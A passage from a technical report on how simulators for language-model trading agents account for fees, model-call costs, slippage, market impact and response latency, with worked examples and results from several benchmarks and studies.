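An agent that knows about fees may also trade less. When Qu and Chen removed the cost-modelling part of their system, the agent's trading costs rose by about 10% from $3,353, an increase of about $335 a year on a $1 million account. The experiment used one model and a few runs, so the size of the effect could easily differ for another agent.

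Xu and colleagues recommend doing both calculations, first subtracting costs from a fixed list of trades with every order size unchanged, then rerunning the agent under conditions that affect its cash or later decisions. To separate the effect of having less cash from the effect of knowing about fees, researchers could charge fees in two versions of the test and include the fee schedule in the prompt for only one. Each version needs several runs because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt.

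### Why the Sharpe ratio can rise when fees go up

On a fixed set of trades, fees can only reduce the final wealth. The Sharpe ratio also depends on how much the returns vary, and as Xu and colleagues point out, fees that differ from day to day change that too. Take four days with returns of 1%, 1%, 1% and 5%, and suppose the agent pays fees that add up to 0.5 percentage points:

| When the agent pays | Total return | Average daily return ÷ standard deviation |
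|---|---|---|
| No fee | 8.2% | 1.00 |
| All on the 5% day | 7.7% | 1.07 |
| Equally on all four days | 7.7% | 0.94 |
| All on one of the 1% days | 7.6% | 0.89 |

Paying the whole fee on the best day brings that day's return closer to the others. The standard deviation falls from 2% to 1.75%, proportionally more than the average does, so the ratio rises even though the investor has less money. A constant daily fee always lowers the ratio, because it reduces the average without changing the standard deviation.

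Real fees are usually much smaller than a portfolio's daily swings, so a rise like this should be rare. Still, the example shows that researchers can't adjust a published Sharpe ratio if they know only the total fees. They have to calculate the ratio from daily returns after costs, and they should report the final wealth next to it.

### The bill for model calls

A trading agent's language model also costs money to run. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and they charge more per token for the reply than for the prompt. Xia and colleagues estimate the yearly bill as trading days × decisions per day × cost per request. Chen and Wang convert a bill of *C* dollars into basis points of an account of *A* dollars as 10,000 × *C*/*A*. The same bill therefore takes a hundred times as many basis points from a $10,000 account as from a $1 million one.

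DeepSeek's peak prices for its V4 Pro model on 23 September 2026, as *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) records them, were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. A call with 15,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens then costs about 4.4 cents. That is close to the average size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's calls in one of the options-trading tasks in *LiveOption*. Over 252 trading days, the bill would be:

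| Calls per trading day | Yearly bill | Share of a $10,000 account | Share of a $1 million account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 | 11 bp | 0.1 bp |
| 9 | $99 | 99 bp | 1 bp |
| 63 | $692 | 692 bp | 7 bp |

A system with nine roles would make nine calls a day if it decided once a day, and 63 if it decided seven times. At 63 calls a day, the small account has to earn 6.9% a year to pay for the model. The account would need at least $69,200 to keep the annual bill below 1% of its value.

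A simpler agent can be very cheap to run. Chen and Wang, who tested whether longer reasoning improves returns, paid $41.98 for 8,088 calls to GPT-5.6 Luna, each covering 25 stocks. A year of daily decisions on 100 stocks took 964 calls, which comes to about $5 at the average price, or about 5 bp of a $10,000 account.

Some providers discount text they have recently processed. According to *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), on 6 May 2026 GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.75 per million new input tokens, $0.075 per million repeated ones and $4.50 per million output tokens. Trading prompts repeat the same rules at every decision, so part of each prompt could qualify. But providers keep the text only for a limited time, so an agent that decides once a day may rarely get the discount. Even if two thirds of the input in the 15,000-token call qualified, the price would fall only from 3.8 cents to about 3.2,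 because the reply accounts for most of the cost.

Failed replies also cost money. In Qu and Chen's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often produced decisions that the software could not read, and retries used up much of its computation. A budget that assumed one call per decision would have been too low for that model.

Chen and Wang keep the bill for running the language model separate from the trading returns because one set of stock scores can serve accounts of any size, or many accounts at once. A simulator for a single investor can instead deduct the bill from cash as it arrives, leaving less for later purchases, as a commission does. In either case, Xia and colleagues want researchers to state the model version, the date of the prices, the number of tokens and the trading profit needed to cover all the costs. Readers also need the account size to judge whether a $692 bill matters.

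## Modelling slippage and market impact

How well a simulator can estimate slippage depends on its price data, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the order gets larger.

### The parts of slippage

Take the earlier order book again, with the best buy order at $99.98 and the best sell order at $100.02. The midpoint is $100.00. An agent decides to buy 500 shares, but by the time its order arrives, every price in the book has risen by three cents. The order buys 200 shares at $100.05 and 300 at $100.08, an average of $100.068. Its slippage of 6.8 cents a share has three parts:

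| Part | Per share | On 500 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price movement while the order waits | 3.0 cents | $15 |
| Half the bid-ask spread | 2.0 cents | $10 |
| Market impact | 1.8 cents | $9 |

In general, if *m*₀ is the midpoint when the agent decides to buy, *m*₁ the midpoint when the order arrives and *s* the spread at that time,

slippage = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + *s*/2 + impact

Every market order costs the agent half the spread. The price can also move either way while the order waits. If the agent's decisions are unrelated to the next move, these gains and losses roughly cancel over many orders. An agent that buys on good news tends to pay more because of the delay, since other people are buying on the same news and pushing the price up. Market impact is the extra cost of an order too large to fill entirely at the best price in the book.

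Slippage on a single order is mostly noise. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) studied 29,509 large orders that Citigroup executed in S&P 500 stocks between December 2001 and June 2003. The average cost was 4 bp, but a quarter of the orders cost more than 19 bp and another quarter beat the starting price by at least 11 bp. A researcher who compares a simulator's fills with a few dozen real ones will therefore learn little about whether the simulator's slippage model is right.

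### Filling at the next open with a fixed charge

The simplest fill model needs only daily prices. It fills the whole order at the next opening price and adds a fixed percentage charge, such as 5 basis points, to cover the spread and market impact. The agent bears any overnight price movement because the opening price includes it.

Charging the same slippage percentage on every stock understates costs for an agent that concentrates on thinly traded stocks and overstates them for one that trades mainly the largest companies. In the Citigroup sample, the average spread was 14 bp, but spreads ranged from 3 bp to 237 bp, so half the spread alone could cost from 1.5 to about 118 bp. Spreads on large US stocks are usually narrower today, but they still differ between stocks.

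Using the same slippage percentage for $1,000 and $10 million overstates the returns of large accounts. The simulator lets the agent buy any number of shares at a price set by other people's orders. Exchanges set the opening price in an auction, and a large enough order would have changed it.

### Filling within a price bar

Each row in a file of daily prices is a price bar, and bars can also cover shorter intervals such as five minutes. A simulator can use a bar's high and low to check whether a limit order could have filled. If an agent offers to buy at $97 and the day's low was $98, the order doesn't fill.

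A price bar doesn't show whether the high or the low came first. Suppose a stock opens at $100, reaches a high of $103 and a low of $97, and closes at $101. An agent that bought at the open has told the simulator to sell at $102 to take a profit, or at $98 to limit a loss. The agent made 2% if the price reached $102 first, but lost 2% if it reached $98 first. Both paths fit the bar, so a simulator that always picks the better one turns many losses into gains. Shorter bars make such cases rarer. XXSim, an open-source simulator for price bars, reconstructs a plausible path within each bar, though according to its documentation, simulated prices will differ from real ones.

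Limit orders cause a subtler error. Many simulators fill a buy order at $97 as soon as the price falls to $97, but on a real exchange, any buyers who placed orders at that price earlier trade first. The agent may therefore get no shares if the price touches $97 and rebounds, whereas its order will fill if the price drops below $97, leaving it with shares that are immediately worth less than it paid. A simulator that fills every order the price touches therefore gives the agent too many good purchases. A stricter rule fills the order only if the price goes below the limit, though this misses some fills the agent would have got.

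A simulator can cap each fill at a fraction of the volume traded in the bar. If 50,000 shares traded in a five-minute bar and the cap is 5%, an order for 4,000 shares fills 2,500 and leaves 1,500 waiting. This cap still lets limit orders fill too easily, because the 50,000 shares traded across the bar's whole price range, and perhaps only a few thousand of them at the agent's limit or better.

### Matching against a recorded order book

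The most detailed fill models rebuild the exchange's order book from recorded data and match the agent's order against it. This takes far more data than a file of prices contains, because most activity on an exchange never results in a trade. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that market orders made up only 2.3% of the recorded messages for the chipmaker AMD in January 2026. Most of the rest were new limit orders and cancellations.

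A market order is matched against the orders in the book, as in the example above, so the simulator can calculate the spread and the immediate impact directly. A limit order has to join a queue. Suppose the agent offers to buy 200 shares at $99.98, where orders for 300 shares are already waiting. If other traders then sell 250 shares at that price, the agent gets nothing. If they sell 400, the first 300 go to the earlier buyers and the agent gets 100, a partial fill.

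Cancellations make it harder to track an order's place in the queue. Some data feeds list every order, while cheaper ones give only the total number of shares at each price. If the total at $99.98 falls by 100 because somebody cancelled, a feed of totals doesn't show whether those shares were ahead of the agent's order or behind it. HftBacktest, an open-source tool, rebuilds the book from such feeds and uses a model to estimate the order's place in the queue. An optimistic model moves the order forward with every cancellation, so it fills too many of the agent's orders.

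Even with perfect data, replaying the recorded order book makes the results of an agent that takes a lot of shares look better than they should. After the agent has bought all 200 shares at $100.02, the next recorded snapshot still shows them, because nobody bought them in the real market. A simulator that doesn't track the agent's purchases would sell it the same 200 shares again a second later. Tracking purchases prevents this, but the recorded data still doesn't show how quickly new sellers would have replaced those shares.

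### The square-root rule

Few benchmarks for trading agents have order-book data, so they estimate impact with a formula. The usual one is the square-root rule:

impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* the stock's daily trading volume, *σ* its daily volatility and *Y* a number that researchers estimate from data. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The rule applies to the total a trader wants to buy, even if the trader splits it into many small orders. A simulator that applies it to each small order separately underestimates the cost. At *Y* = 1 and 2% volatility, an order for 1% of the daily volume costs 20 bp, but if the simulator treated it as a hundred separate orders for 0.01% each, the cost would be only 2 bp of each order's value, and so only 2 bp of the total.

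The strongest evidence for the square-root rule comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used almost eight years of data identifying the trading account behind every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The study treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same trader as one large order and measured how the price moved. Across 2,299 datasets on liquid stocks, the average exponent was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The exponent varied between stocks about as much as sampling error alone would produce. The average *Y* was 0.842, higher than the figure of about 0.5 that Nigmatulin and colleagues take as typical of other studies.

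The impact of the small orders that most trading agents place is less clear. Sato and Kanazawa expect it to be proportional to order size, which would make it smaller than the square-root law predicts. But *The "double" square-root law* (2025), also using Tokyo data, found that even the impact of single market orders follows the square root. It also found that orders belonging to a larger purchase have no special impact, which suggests that impact comes from the mechanics of trading and not from what the buyer knows. If so, an agent that picks stocks at random would move prices as much as a well-informed one.

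### Temporary and permanent impact

The square-root rule gives the size of the price movement but not how long it lasts. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, split impact into two parts. Temporary impact is the worse price a trader accepts to trade quickly, and it disappears before the next trade. Permanent impact changes the market price for everyone, at least until the trader has finished. For a trader who sells a holding in slices, the market price after slice *k* is

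*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + random movement − permanent impact of slice *k*

while the trader receives

*S*ₖ₋₁ − temporary impact of slice *k*

Suppose an agent wants to sell 2,000 shares at $100. Each 1,000 shares sold permanently lowers the market price by one cent. Selling 1,000 shares at once also requires a temporary discount of two cents, and selling 2,000 at once requires four. If the agent sells everything at once, it receives $99.96 a share and loses $80 against the starting price. If it sells in two equal slices, it gets $99.98 a share for the first and $99.97 for the second, and loses $50. The market price ends at $99.98 either way. But the price could move for unrelated reasons before the second sale. Almgren and Chriss work out how fast to sell for a given tolerance of that risk.

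A replay with a cost formula normally includes only temporary market impact. The agent pays more for its shares, but the next price comes from the recorded data as if the agent hadn't traded. To add permanent impact, the simulator has to shift all later prices too. Shifting them can make an agent look better, because its purchases raise the value of the shares it already owns until it tries to sell them.

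Almgren and colleagues fitted both parts to the Citigroup orders. The permanent part was close to proportional to the order's size. The temporary part grew with the speed of trading to the power 0.6, and they could reject a square root. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Tokyo result, which relates the whole price movement to the size of the order. In the fitted model, buying 10% of IBM's daily volume costs 32 bp over a tenth of a trading day and 18 bp over half a day, with time measured by the market's trading volume.

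The fit excluded orders below 0.25% of a stock's daily volume. A $10,000 order in a stock that trades $1 billion a day is 1/250 of that cutoff, so the fit provides almost no evidence about its market impact.

### The cost of an order in rta-bench-1

Wang's benchmark combines a fill at the next open with an impact formula. Each fill costs

5 bp + overnight gap/10 + *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

where the overnight gap is the change between the closing price and the next opening price, and *V* is the stock's average daily volume. No order may exceed 1% of *V*. For a stock with 2% daily volatility and $1 billion traded a day, on a morning when it opens 1% higher, a purchase costs:

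| Order | Share of daily volume | Fixed charge | Gap charge | Impact | Total | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.001% | 5 bp | 10 bp | 0.6 bp | 15.6 bp | $16 |
| $625,000 | 0.0625% | 5 bp | 10 bp | 5 bp | 20 bp | $1,250 |
| $10 million | 1% | 5 bp | 10 bp | 20 bp | 35 bp | $35,000 |

The agent already pays for the gap because its order fills at the opening price, and the gap charge is added to that. The charge is presumably included because fills tend to be worse on mornings when the price has jumped.

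Agents in rta-bench-1 start with $100,000 and hold up to ten stocks, so $10,000 is a plausible order size. At that size, the impact term is about 63 cents and has almost no effect on the results. An agent could put its entire starting account into one stock without exceeding the 1% limit unless that stock traded less than $10 million a day, and the benchmark's large companies trade far more. Impact matters at smaller order sizes in small companies. With 4% volatility and $10 million traded a day, the same $10,000 order would cost about 13 bp, or $13, in impact.

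For the $10 million order, 20 bp is probably somewhat high. Wang's formula sets *Y* to 1, while the estimates are 0.5 and 0.84. It also charges the full price movement on every share, although a trader who buys gradually pays less for the early shares. If the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the trader pays on average two thirds of the final movement. Together, these two corrections reduce the cost to 7 to 11 bp. The Citigroup model gives about 8 bp if the stock turns over as slowly as IBM did and the trader buys over a tenth of the day. But rta-bench-1 fills the whole order at once at the open, which should cost more than buying gradually, so a high charge is defensible.

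### StockSim's two modes

*StockSim*, a simulator for language-model agents from the National Technical University of Athens, offers two of these levels of detail. Its order-level mode works with individual orders and an order book, while its candlestick mode fills orders from price bars. Both modes use the same market data, news and technical indicators, so researchers can change how orders fill without rebuilding the agent.

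The published demonstration hardly uses these features. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, traded NVIDIA shares from 28 April to 28 June 2025, deciding once a day and placing their orders before the market opened. Starting with $100,000, o3 gained 29.6% with nine trades and o4-mini gained 7.3% with 31.

Trading costs could not have changed that ranking, because o3 was ahead and traded less. It traded about $368,000 in total, compared with $931,000 for the other model, so a charge of 5 bp would have cost them roughly $184 and $466. A higher percentage would have widened o3's lead further. The average order was $30,000 to $41,000, which is tiny for one of the world's most heavily traded stocks. The models placed their orders before the open, so it made no difference whether they took two seconds or two minutes to reply.

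The demonstration therefore doesn't show how *StockSim*'s agents would handle slow replies during the trading day, partial fills, or stocks in which their orders move the price. Because it covers only one stock over two months, it also can't show whether o3 is the better trader or just held more NVIDIA while the price was rising.

*StockSim* also reports identical results from repeated runs with up to 500 rule-based agents, and presents this as evidence that the simulator is correct. The result shows that experiments are repeatable, but a simulator with a wrong fill rule would produce the same wrong fills every time, so the fills still need to be compared with real ones.

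### Recorded traders do not react

In all the fill models so far, the other traders can't react to the agent, because a replay repeats what they did on a day when the agent wasn't there. If an agent bought every share on offer at $100.02 in a real market, sellers might raise their prices, other buyers might rush in, and market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, might briefly stop quoting prices.

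Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted a series of 100 purchases into a replay of each of five US stocks and found no relationship between the amount bought and the later price in any of them. An impact formula adjusts the cost of the trade but leaves later prices unchanged.

This matters very little for a single $10,000 order in a large stock, which gives other traders hardly anything to react to. It matters for large accounts and thinly traded stocks, and it could also matter when many people use the same model. If 1,000 customers' agents all buy $10,000 of the same stock at the same market open, their orders total $10 million. Testing one agent at a time would miss the combined effect, because each agent's simulator would estimate 0.6 bp of impact, while the same formula applied to the total gives 20 bp.

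### Building a market that responds

In an artificial market, simulated traders can see the agent's order and react to it. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) presents a simulated exchange on which tens of thousands of programs can trade, each with its own strategy. The programs send their orders as messages, which take time to arrive. Byrd and colleagues argue that this design needs no separate slippage model, because other orders execute while the agent's is on its way. In one of their examples, a large purchase raises the price immediately and then changes the other programs' estimates of the stock's value.

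ABIDES also lets researchers run the same trading day twice, once with an order (say, to buy a million IBM shares at 10 a.m.) and once without it, which is impossible on a real exchange. Each program has its own source of random numbers, so the extra order doesn't change the other programs' random choices. Any difference between the two days therefore comes from the order and the reactions to it.

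How much an order moves the price depends on which programs the researchers include. More market makers would probably reduce the effect. The 2019 version also had no opening auction, so it couldn't test trading at the open, the only time agents like Wang's trade.

*MarketSim* (2026) adds language models to a market of this kind. Because language models are too slow to place thousands of orders a second, each simulated investment firm has two levels. A language model acts as fund manager, using news, company reports and market data to estimate the stock's value and set the weights of several trading strategies. Simple rule-based traders then pick strategies according to those weights and place the orders. Small investors and market makers, also rule-based, bring the total to more than 15,000 participants.

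In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira solves the speed problem differently. The simulator collects the models' orders and matches them all at the end of each round. No order loses out by arriving later than another in the same round, so this design can't measure what a slow reply costs.

Other simulators mix recorded and simulated orders. Byrd's *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* feeds a real day's orders into the same book as simulated traders' orders. *SIMP* also combines recorded order-book data with synthetic traders who move the price. Mixing the two keeps much of the real day's detail, but only the simulated traders can respond to the agent.

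A statistical model can also generate the order flow without simulating individual traders. One common type bases the chance of each new order or cancellation on how many shares are waiting at each price. It does not track past trades, so a large purchase affects later orders only through its effect on the book. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds a running total of recent buying and selling, in which older trades count for less. After a lot of buying, this total makes the next trades more likely to push the price back down. As a result, the price rises quickly at the start of a large purchase, then more slowly, and partly falls back afterwards, as in real markets.

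### Checking whether the response is realistic

Most checks measure how closely a simulated market resembles a real one. *MarketSim* reproduces five well-known patterns of stock markets and follows actual prices during events such as the tariff shock of April 2025, with an average error of 3.48%. That error is less impressive than it sounds, because a flat line would have a smaller error for any stock that stayed within 3% of some price throughout the test. Even a simulation that matched historical prices perfectly could respond wrongly to an order that wasn't in the historical data.

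Nigmatulin and colleagues directly tested how prices respond to orders, using five neural networks that generate order-book messages much as a language model generates text. For AMD, they gave each network a stretch of real messages, inserted a purchase of about 20 shares, and had it generate about 400 messages before they inserted the next purchase, up to 100 in total. They repeated the test with sales and took half the difference between the two price movements, which cancels any drift unrelated to the orders.

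They also ran each test a second time with the orders hidden from the network. The simulated exchange still filled them, so this run shows how far the price moves just from removing shares from the book. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the network could see the orders. The networks had learned to react to a large buyer, although they were trained only to predict the next message.

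But the networks overreacted to orders. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, against 0.5 for the square-root rule, so large orders became too expensive relative to small ones. The networks' estimates of *Y* were between 2.2 and 8.6 on AMD, compared with about 0.5 in real markets. They reached 50 on Electronic Arts, the one stock missing from the training data. After a large purchase in a real market, the price usually loses about a third of its rise fairly soon and about half in the end. None of the networks convincingly reproduced this fall. Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks' memory is too short to retain the price from before the purchase.

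The networks that generated the most realistic messages did not reliably respond more realistically. On Microsoft stock, networks with more realistic messages tended to respond less realistically. A simulator's good score for resemblance is therefore no reason to trust its fills, and researchers have to test its responses separately.

Much simpler methods estimated cost more accurately. When the researchers took a plain replay of AMD and shifted its later prices by a fixed rule after each purchase, *Y* was between 0.96 and 1.46, which is still too high but lower than for any of the networks. A replay with an impact formula is currently the safer choice for estimating what one agent's order would cost.

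## Modelling the delay between decision and order

Trading continues while a model generates its reply, so the market has moved by the time the agent's order arrives. A simulator needs a rule for the price the agent gets after this delay. The rule hardly matters for an agent that decides overnight, but it can change the result for one that trades during the day.

### Where the time goes

Latency is the time between the market data the agent saw and the arrival of its order at the exchange. Some of this time passes before the model starts work. A live price feed may be a fraction of a second behind the market, but an agent that reads only finished five-minute bars can be using a price almost five minutes old. Inference, the time the model takes to read the prompt and write its reply, adds to the delay. Some agents also spend time calling tools, such as a news search, or waiting for other agents'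 responses. The order then travels through the broker's systems to the exchange, which takes a moment to match it.

Inference time depends mostly on how much the model writes, because it produces its reply one token at a time. Many models can also reason before they answer, writing out intermediate steps that can be much longer than the answer. In Chen and Wang's stock-scoring experiment, DeepSeek-Flash's answers averaged about 1,200 tokens, and with reasoning switched on the model wrote about 22,000 more tokens first. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the answer alone takes 12 seconds and the full reply takes almost four minutes.

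A team of agents takes longer to decide if its members have to wait for each other. Suppose four analysts work at the same time and the slowest takes 20 seconds. Two researchers then debate, with two turns each at 15 seconds a turn, and a trader needs 10 seconds to decide. The total is 90 seconds, of which the debate takes 60 because each speaker needs the previous speaker's text. Waiting for a model's reply can also delay an emergency stop. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic trading systems and found that none of the papers describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model.

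The network adds very little to this four-minute delay. Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, put the minimum delay to the New York Stock Exchange at 21 microseconds from the other side of Manhattan and 13 milliseconds from Seattle. Four minutes is about 18,000 times as long as the Seattle delay. A faster connection to the exchange would therefore barely help a language-model agent, but a shorter reply from the model could save minutes.

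### Four ways to simulate a delay

| Method | What a slow reply costs the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the market | Nothing | Lets the agent trade at an old price |
| Fixed delay | The same for every model | Can't compare fast and slow models |
| Measured delay | The price movement during the actual wait | Changes with the speed of the model's servers |
| Rounds | Nothing within a round | The length of a round is arbitrary |

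The simplest simulators stop the clock while the model generates its decision. This is harmless when the market is closed. In rta-bench-1, the agent decides after the close and its orders fill at the next open, 17½ hours later on an ordinary weeknight. A model that takes four minutes therefore gets the same price as one that takes two seconds. During the trading day, however, a frozen clock lets an agent take four minutes to respond to the 10:00 price and still trade at that price.

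The simulator can instead apply a fixed delay to every order, as Xue does in a stress test with delays of one and three price bars. Delays shorter than a bar are hard to represent. An agent that sees the five-minute bar ending at 10:00 and replies in 30 seconds should trade at the 10:00:30 price, but the data may include only the prices at 10:00 and 10:05.

With daily prices, researchers set the delay by choosing the price at which an order fills. An order based on today's close can fill at that close, at the next open or at the next close, which means a delay of zero, one night or one day. In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) audited 30 studies of trading systems and gave full credit for an assumption only if an informed reader could reconstruct or test it. They found that the studies generally describe the design of their agents more clearly than the assumptions behind their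 returns. They also include an example with ten US stocks, intended only as an illustration, of how much costs and timing can reduce an active strategy's results.

A more realistic simulator measures how long the agent takes to respond and advances the market by the same amount of time. Suppose an agent sees the order book at 10:00:00 and replies 30 seconds later. The simulator replays the recorded orders up to 10:00:30, plus a few milliseconds for network delay, then matches the agent's order against the resulting book.

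Byrd's simulator, which feeds a real day's orders into a simulated exchange, keeps one clock for the market and another for each agent. When an agent is busy, its clock runs ahead of the market's, and the simulator holds back any messages for it until the market's clock catches up. Each agent also has a minimum network delay, to which the simulator adds a random amount. The simulator jumps from each order or message to the next, so it doesn't have to count through the waiting time.

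Byrd built this for small programs that react quickly. If a language model took 30 seconds to reply and a new snapshot of the order book arrived every five seconds, six would be waiting when it finished. An agent that answered them in turn would fall further behind with every reply. A simulator for language models therefore needs an extra rule, such as passing on only the newest snapshot.

The simulator can also match all orders at the end of each round, as Lopez-Lira's does. This suits a study of how models value shares, but it assumes that nothing happens in the market until the slowest model has finished.

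Tests on live prices don't need to simulate inference time, because the market keeps moving while the model runs. But they may leave out the time an order takes to reach a broker or exchange. By default, the real-time tasks in *OpenFinGym* (2026), a set of finance tests for language-model agents, fill orders inside the same program against the latest market snapshot, so this delay is missing unless researchers add it.

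### Keeping a measured delay repeatable

The same prompt might take 8 seconds on a quiet server and 25 on a busy one. If the simulator uses the measured delay, the order fills at a different price, the next prompt contains a different balance, and the model may make different decisions from then on. Two runs of the same agent could end with different returns only because the server load differed.

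The remedy is to store each reply with the time it took. On a rerun, the simulator looks up the reply, advances the market clock by the stored time and fills the order at the same price as before. Xue already stores replies under the model's name and a hash of the prompt, a short code that differs if the prompt changes at all. The prompts contain no timestamps, so identical situations always produce the same code.

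One of Xue's comparisons shows why stored replies matter. Two sets of trading conditions differed only in a limit on order size that the small accounts never reached, so every agent should have traded identically under both. Eleven of the 12 did, but the twelfth, a language model, had returned different replies when queried again. The difference in its trading disappeared when Xue replayed it from stored replies.

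Stored delays can be reused only while the prompts stay the same. If a researcher raises the trading fee, the balances in the prompts change, the stored replies no longer match, and the model has to answer again at whatever speed its servers run that day. To keep such comparisons fair, the simulator can use a fixed seed to draw the delay for each new reply from a list of earlier measurements. The list should include the slow replies, which an average would hide. If 19 replies take 10 seconds and one takes two minutes, the average is only 15.5 seconds.

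Researchers can also keep the agent's orders fixed and look up what each would have cost after half or twice the recorded delay. This needs no new calls to the model, but it measures only the effect on the prices of those orders. With different fills, the agent might have placed different orders later.

### How far the price moves while the model thinks

A stock's typical move grows with the square root of time, provided that its price changes are independent of each other. A US trading day lasts 6½ hours, or 23,400 seconds, so

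typical move in *t* seconds = daily volatility × √(*t*/23,400)

For a stock with 2% daily volatility, this gives:

| Delay | Typical move | On a $10,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 13 milliseconds | 0.15 bp | $0.15 |
| 1 second | 1.3 bp | $1.31 |
| 30 seconds | 7 bp | $7.16 |
| 4 minutes | 20 bp | $20 |
| 1 hour | 78 bp | $78 |

The calculation spreads the day's volatility evenly over trading hours. In practice some of it comes overnight, and prices usually move faster than average just after the open and after important news.

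If the agent's decisions are unrelated to price moves over the next 30 seconds, the gains and losses from a 30-second delay roughly cancel. When the price typically moves 7 bp in that time, the average effect per trade over 100 trades would typically be only 0.7 bp, in either direction.

This noise can still affect a ranking. If an agent moves its whole account into or out of one stock 20 times, with a four-minute delay each time, the random price movements typically add up to about 0.9% of the account. That is as large as some leads in *StockBench*, so a lead of that size should not count as evidence that one agent trades better.

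### When a signal fades

A delay costs money on average if the agent's forecast is right and the price makes part of the predicted move before the order arrives. Suppose the agent correctly expects a stock to rise by *A*, and half of the remaining rise happens in every period of length *h*. After a delay *d*, the agent has missed

*A* × (1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*))

If the expected rise is 20 bp and *h* is ten minutes, a 30-second delay costs 0.7 bp and a four-minute delay costs 4.8 bp. If *h* is only ten seconds, the 30-second delay costs 17.5 bp, leaving only 2.5 bp to earn. For a forecast that plays out over weeks, both delays are negligible.

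A loss this small is hard to measure because the noise is much larger. A researcher would need more than 400 trades to distinguish a 0.7 bp cost from the typical 7 bp price movement in 30 seconds, and many agents place far fewer trades than that in a whole test.

Some evidence suggests that language models' trading decisions lose value within days. When Yu and colleagues carried out agents' decisions late in *LiveTradeBench*, the agents systematically did worse. They take this as a sign that the agents respond to current market conditions rather than trade at random. But the benchmark ran for only 50 days, so even a consistent pattern may reflect one or two market swings. The test also doesn't measure how much agents would lose from a delay of seconds or minutes.

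Wang looked at shorter delays, using hourly prices from 2026 for the ten stocks with the most headlines about earnings and company forecasts. Each simulated trade bought after good news or sold short after bad news and ended at the next day's close. Wang compared its return with that of a fund tracking the S&P 500:

| | Earnings and forecasts | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 143 | 770 |
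| Move in the first hour | +0.40% | +0.09% |
| Left after an hour, minus costs | +0.41% | +0.17% |
| Left at the next open, minus costs | +0.31% | +0.04% |

Price moves in the first hour after a headline were statistically significant, but the returns still available afterwards were not. Wang concludes that an agent trading an hour after the headline earns no measurable return.

Trading an hour after earnings news may still be profitable, but the estimate is very uncertain. Before trading costs of 0.1 percentage points, the average move still to come after an hour was 0.51%, more than the price had moved in the first hour. After costs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3% to +1.1%, which is consistent with a loss or with a very profitable strategy. Wang's rule-based trades also don't test whether a language model could pick out the headlines worth trading on.

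About two thirds of the earnings and forecast headlines came out when the market was closed, and those moved prices the most, by 0.68% in the first hour. An agent could catch that move only by trading before the open or after the close. Spreads are usually wider then, so Wang's cost of 5 bp per side is probably too low for such trades.

Hourly prices can't show whether a four-minute reply is too slow. For the last 58 trading days, Wang also had five-minute prices, but these covered only 38 events about earnings and forecasts. Trades at the first available price earned an average of 0.28%, which was not statistically significant, and waiting up to an hour made no measurable difference. These data don't show how much of a headline's value an agent loses while it generates a reply.

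### When others trade first

Delay can also be expensive if several traders follow the same signal, because the fastest takes the best prices. Byrd and colleagues tested this in an artificial market with 1,000 background traders and ten rule-based traders that all followed the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. They placed the ten at random distances from the exchange, which gave them delays between 333 nanoseconds and 13 milliseconds, and simulated 600 trading days.

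The trader closest to the exchange made an average of $2,681 a day, while the second closest lost $3,297 and the furthest lost $24,474. Traders' rank by distance mattered more than the delay itself, and the closest trader did well even on days when it was far from the exchange. In a related experiment, once a trader was faster than its nearest rival, getting even closer did not increase its profit.

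The dollar amounts depend on Byrd and colleagues' market design, but the finding about rank is relevant to language models. A model that replies in 0.7 seconds is more than 50 times slower than the slowest trader in the experiment. It can't compete for a signal that many fast programs already use, and cutting its reply time to 0.4 seconds wouldn't help. Speed could still matter among language-model agents themselves, for example if many of them act on the same headline and faster programs have ignored it.

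### HFTBench: a trading game with a price on speed

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment on language models and trading speed. Its simulator, HFTBench, gives an agent $10,000 and second-by-second data for Nvidia and Amazon on 5 August 2024. The simulator calls the model only when it detects a price gap of more than 2%, then waits a minute before the next call. Faster replies get better prices, and this advantage shrinks linearly as response time grows.

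The researchers tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in several sizes. They also compressed the models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster but can damage its answers. The best six results were:

| Model size | Average bits per number | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
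| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The larger model made more money when it was faster, while the smaller one lost money at every speed. Compressing the larger model further cut its response time to 623 ms, but the return fell to 12.9%. At 558 ms and below, its answers were useless and it earned nothing.

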